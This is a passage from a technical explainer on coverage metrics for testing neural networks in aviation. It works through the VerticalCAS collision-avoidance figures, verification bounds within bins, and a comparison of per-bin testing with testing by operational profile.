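r_cov = (combinations with at least one scenario) / (combinations required)

Coverage is sufficient only if r_cov = 1. Otherwise the method lists the missing combinations, which testers can turn into new scenarios. This goes further than ForMuLA, where EASA and Collins Aerospace judged a similar division of the ODD by eye.

Other definitions of coverage are easier to satisfy by accident. One counts everything inside the smallest convex shape that contains all the tests, so for the three-unit network, two tests at s = 0 and s = 1 would cover the whole range of s. Another adds up the volumes of spheres centered on the tests, which can give more than 100% when the spheres overlap.

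### The VerticalCAS figures

Stefani and colleagues applied the method to VerticalCAS, a collision avoidance system that tells pilots to climb or descend. They had 1.97 million recorded states from their earlier simulations. Five variables describe each state:

| Variable | Range | Bins at first | Bins used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altitude relative to the other aircraft | −1,500 to 1,500 ft | 100 | 100 |
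| Own vertical rate | −3,200 to 3,200 ft/min | 32 | 32 |
| Other aircraft's vertical rate | −3,200 to 3,200 ft/min | 32 | 1 |
| Time to closest approach | 0 to 60 s | 60 | 60 |
| Previous advisory | nine values | 9 | 1 |

The first set of bins has 55,296,000 combinations. Treating the other aircraft's vertical rate and the previous advisory as one bin each reduces this to 192,000.

They then removed two groups of combinations. The first contains encounters in which the aircraft are too far apart vertically to collide in the time left. A conflict means coming within 100 ft, and in these scenarios the other aircraft flies level. With τ seconds left, the largest altitude difference that matters is therefore

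h_max = 100 ft + (3,200 ft/min) · τ

up to the 1,500 ft limit of the ODD. At 10 seconds this is 633 ft, and after about 26 seconds the whole range matters. The second group contains encounters in which the aircraft are already moving apart vertically. Together these rules leave 76,416 combinations, a reduction of 60.2%.

| | Before removal | After removal |
|---|---|---|
| Combinations | 192,000 | 76,416 |
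| Combinations with data | 6,455 | 2,001 |
| Coverage | 3.36% | 2.62% |

So nearly two million recorded states cover less than 3% of the required combinations. The number of tests is a poor guide to coverage, since each occupied combination in the larger table holds about 300 states on average. Random draws, with every required combination equally likely, would have reached all of them after about 900,000 states on average. Stefani and colleagues expected the low figure because nobody had designed the old simulations for coverage, and they present the case as a demonstration of the method.

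They also say that the reduction discards no safety-relevant combination, which is too strong. The altitude limit is sound as long as the other aircraft flies level, because it follows from how fast an aircraft can climb. But whether diverging aircraft are safe depends on the network's advice. For example, the method removes the case where the pilot's aircraft is 200 ft below the other one and descending, with 20 seconds to closest approach. If the network wrongly tells the pilot to climb, an average climb of 600 ft per minute brings the two aircraft to the same altitude at closest approach.

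The larger reduction, from 55 million to 192,000, also needs a better justification. The previous advisory helps determine the advice, so a fault could appear only after one of its nine values. Each of the 192,000 combinations represents 288 of the original ones, and a single test exercises one of those 288. Reaching r_cov = 1 with one test per required combination would exercise 0.14% of the original 55 million.

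### A covered bin can contain a failure

The ratio r_cov doesn't depend on whether the tests pass, and even a passing test leaves most of its bin unexamined. The three-unit network with tolerance 0.4 shows this with five bins:

| Bin | Test | Output | Result | Failures in the bin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.2 | 0.1 | 0 | pass | none |
| 0.2 to 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.1 | pass | none |
| 0.4 to 0.6 | 0.42 | 0.34 | pass | 0.45 to 0.55 |
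| 0.6 to 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.1 | pass | none |
| 0.8 to 1 | 0.9 | 0 | pass | none |

Every bin has a test and every test passes, so r_cov = 1, but the network fails on half of the middle bin. Stefani and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and call coverage "necessary but not sufficient". They compare it with a model of ordinary software testing in which a test reveals a fault only if it runs the faulty code, the fault disturbs the program's state, and the disturbance reaches the output. Covering a bin meets only the first of these conditions.

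Smaller bins help, but tests can still miss failures narrower than a bin. A proof for the whole bin rules out such failures. In this example, a complete verifier would prove stability for the four outer bins and return a counterexample, such as s = 0.5, for the middle one. With a tolerance of 0.6, it could prove stability for all five.

Stability alone doesn't make the answers correct, so each bin still needs a test. Let t be the tested point, x any other point in the same bin, and g the correct answer. Then

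|f(x) − g(x)| ≤ |f(x) − f(t)| + |f(t) − g(t)| + |g(t) − g(x)|

The proof limits the first term, the test measures the second, and the third is how much the correct answer varies within the bin. Suppose a network estimates the distance to a runway. If its output provably changes by at most 5 m within the bin, its error at the tested point is 3 m, and the true distance varies by at most 10 m, then its error is at most 18 m anywhere in the bin. This bound also gives a reason to choose a particular bin size, which the coverage ratio does not, because one test would give r_cov = 1 if a single bin covered the whole ODD.

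For VerticalCAS, such proofs look feasible because the network has few inputs. If each proof took one second, checking all 76,416 combinations would take about 21 hours. In bins where the correct advice switches from "climb" to "descend", the verifier should check that the network gives one of the acceptable advisories, not that its advice stays the same.

Camera networks are harder because a bin such as "light fog, early morning, wet runway" contains countless images, and EASA notes that nobody can list every possible background. A proof for the bin needs a mathematical description of those images, and that description has the same limits as the fog blends and image generators.

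### Every bin, or the bins that matter most in use?

Requiring a test in every bin doesn't account for how often inputs fall in each bin. Stefani and colleagues contrast this requirement with RELAI, a testing scheme by Cotroneo and colleagues that chooses inputs according to an operational profile (how often each kind of input is expected in use). Which approach is better depends on the kind of fault the tester is worried about.

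In an invented example, an ODD has 1,000 bins and the budget allows 10,000 tests. Ten common bins each account for 9% of use, and the 990 rare bins share the remaining 10%. Fault A affects 1% of one common bin, and fault B affects all of one rare bin.

| | Share of inputs affected | Chance of missing it with 10 random tests in every bin | Chance of missing it with tests drawn from expected use |
|---|---|---|---|
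| Fault A | 0.09% | 90% | 0.01% |
| Fault B | 0.01% | 0% | 36% |

Testing by expected use almost always finds the fault that will cause more failures, but it would leave about 360 of the rare bins untested. Leaving them untested is hard to defend for a collision avoidance system, because the system exists to handle dangerous encounters, which are rare.

Stefani and colleagues accept that treating all combinations of conditions equally can waste effort on improbable ones, and they allow testers to remove unlikely combinations if the authority agrees. The authority would need to check the total probability of the removed combinations. In this example, each rare bin accounts for only 0.01% of use, so a filter applied to each bin separately could remove all 990, which together make up a tenth of use.

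A mixed plan does better than either extreme. Running one test in each bin takes 1,000 of the 10,000 tests and is certain to find fault B. Drawing the other 9,000 from expected use leaves about a 0.03% chance of missing fault A. Only those 9,000 should count towards the estimated failure rate in service, because the first 1,000 include rare conditions far more often than the aircraft will meet them.
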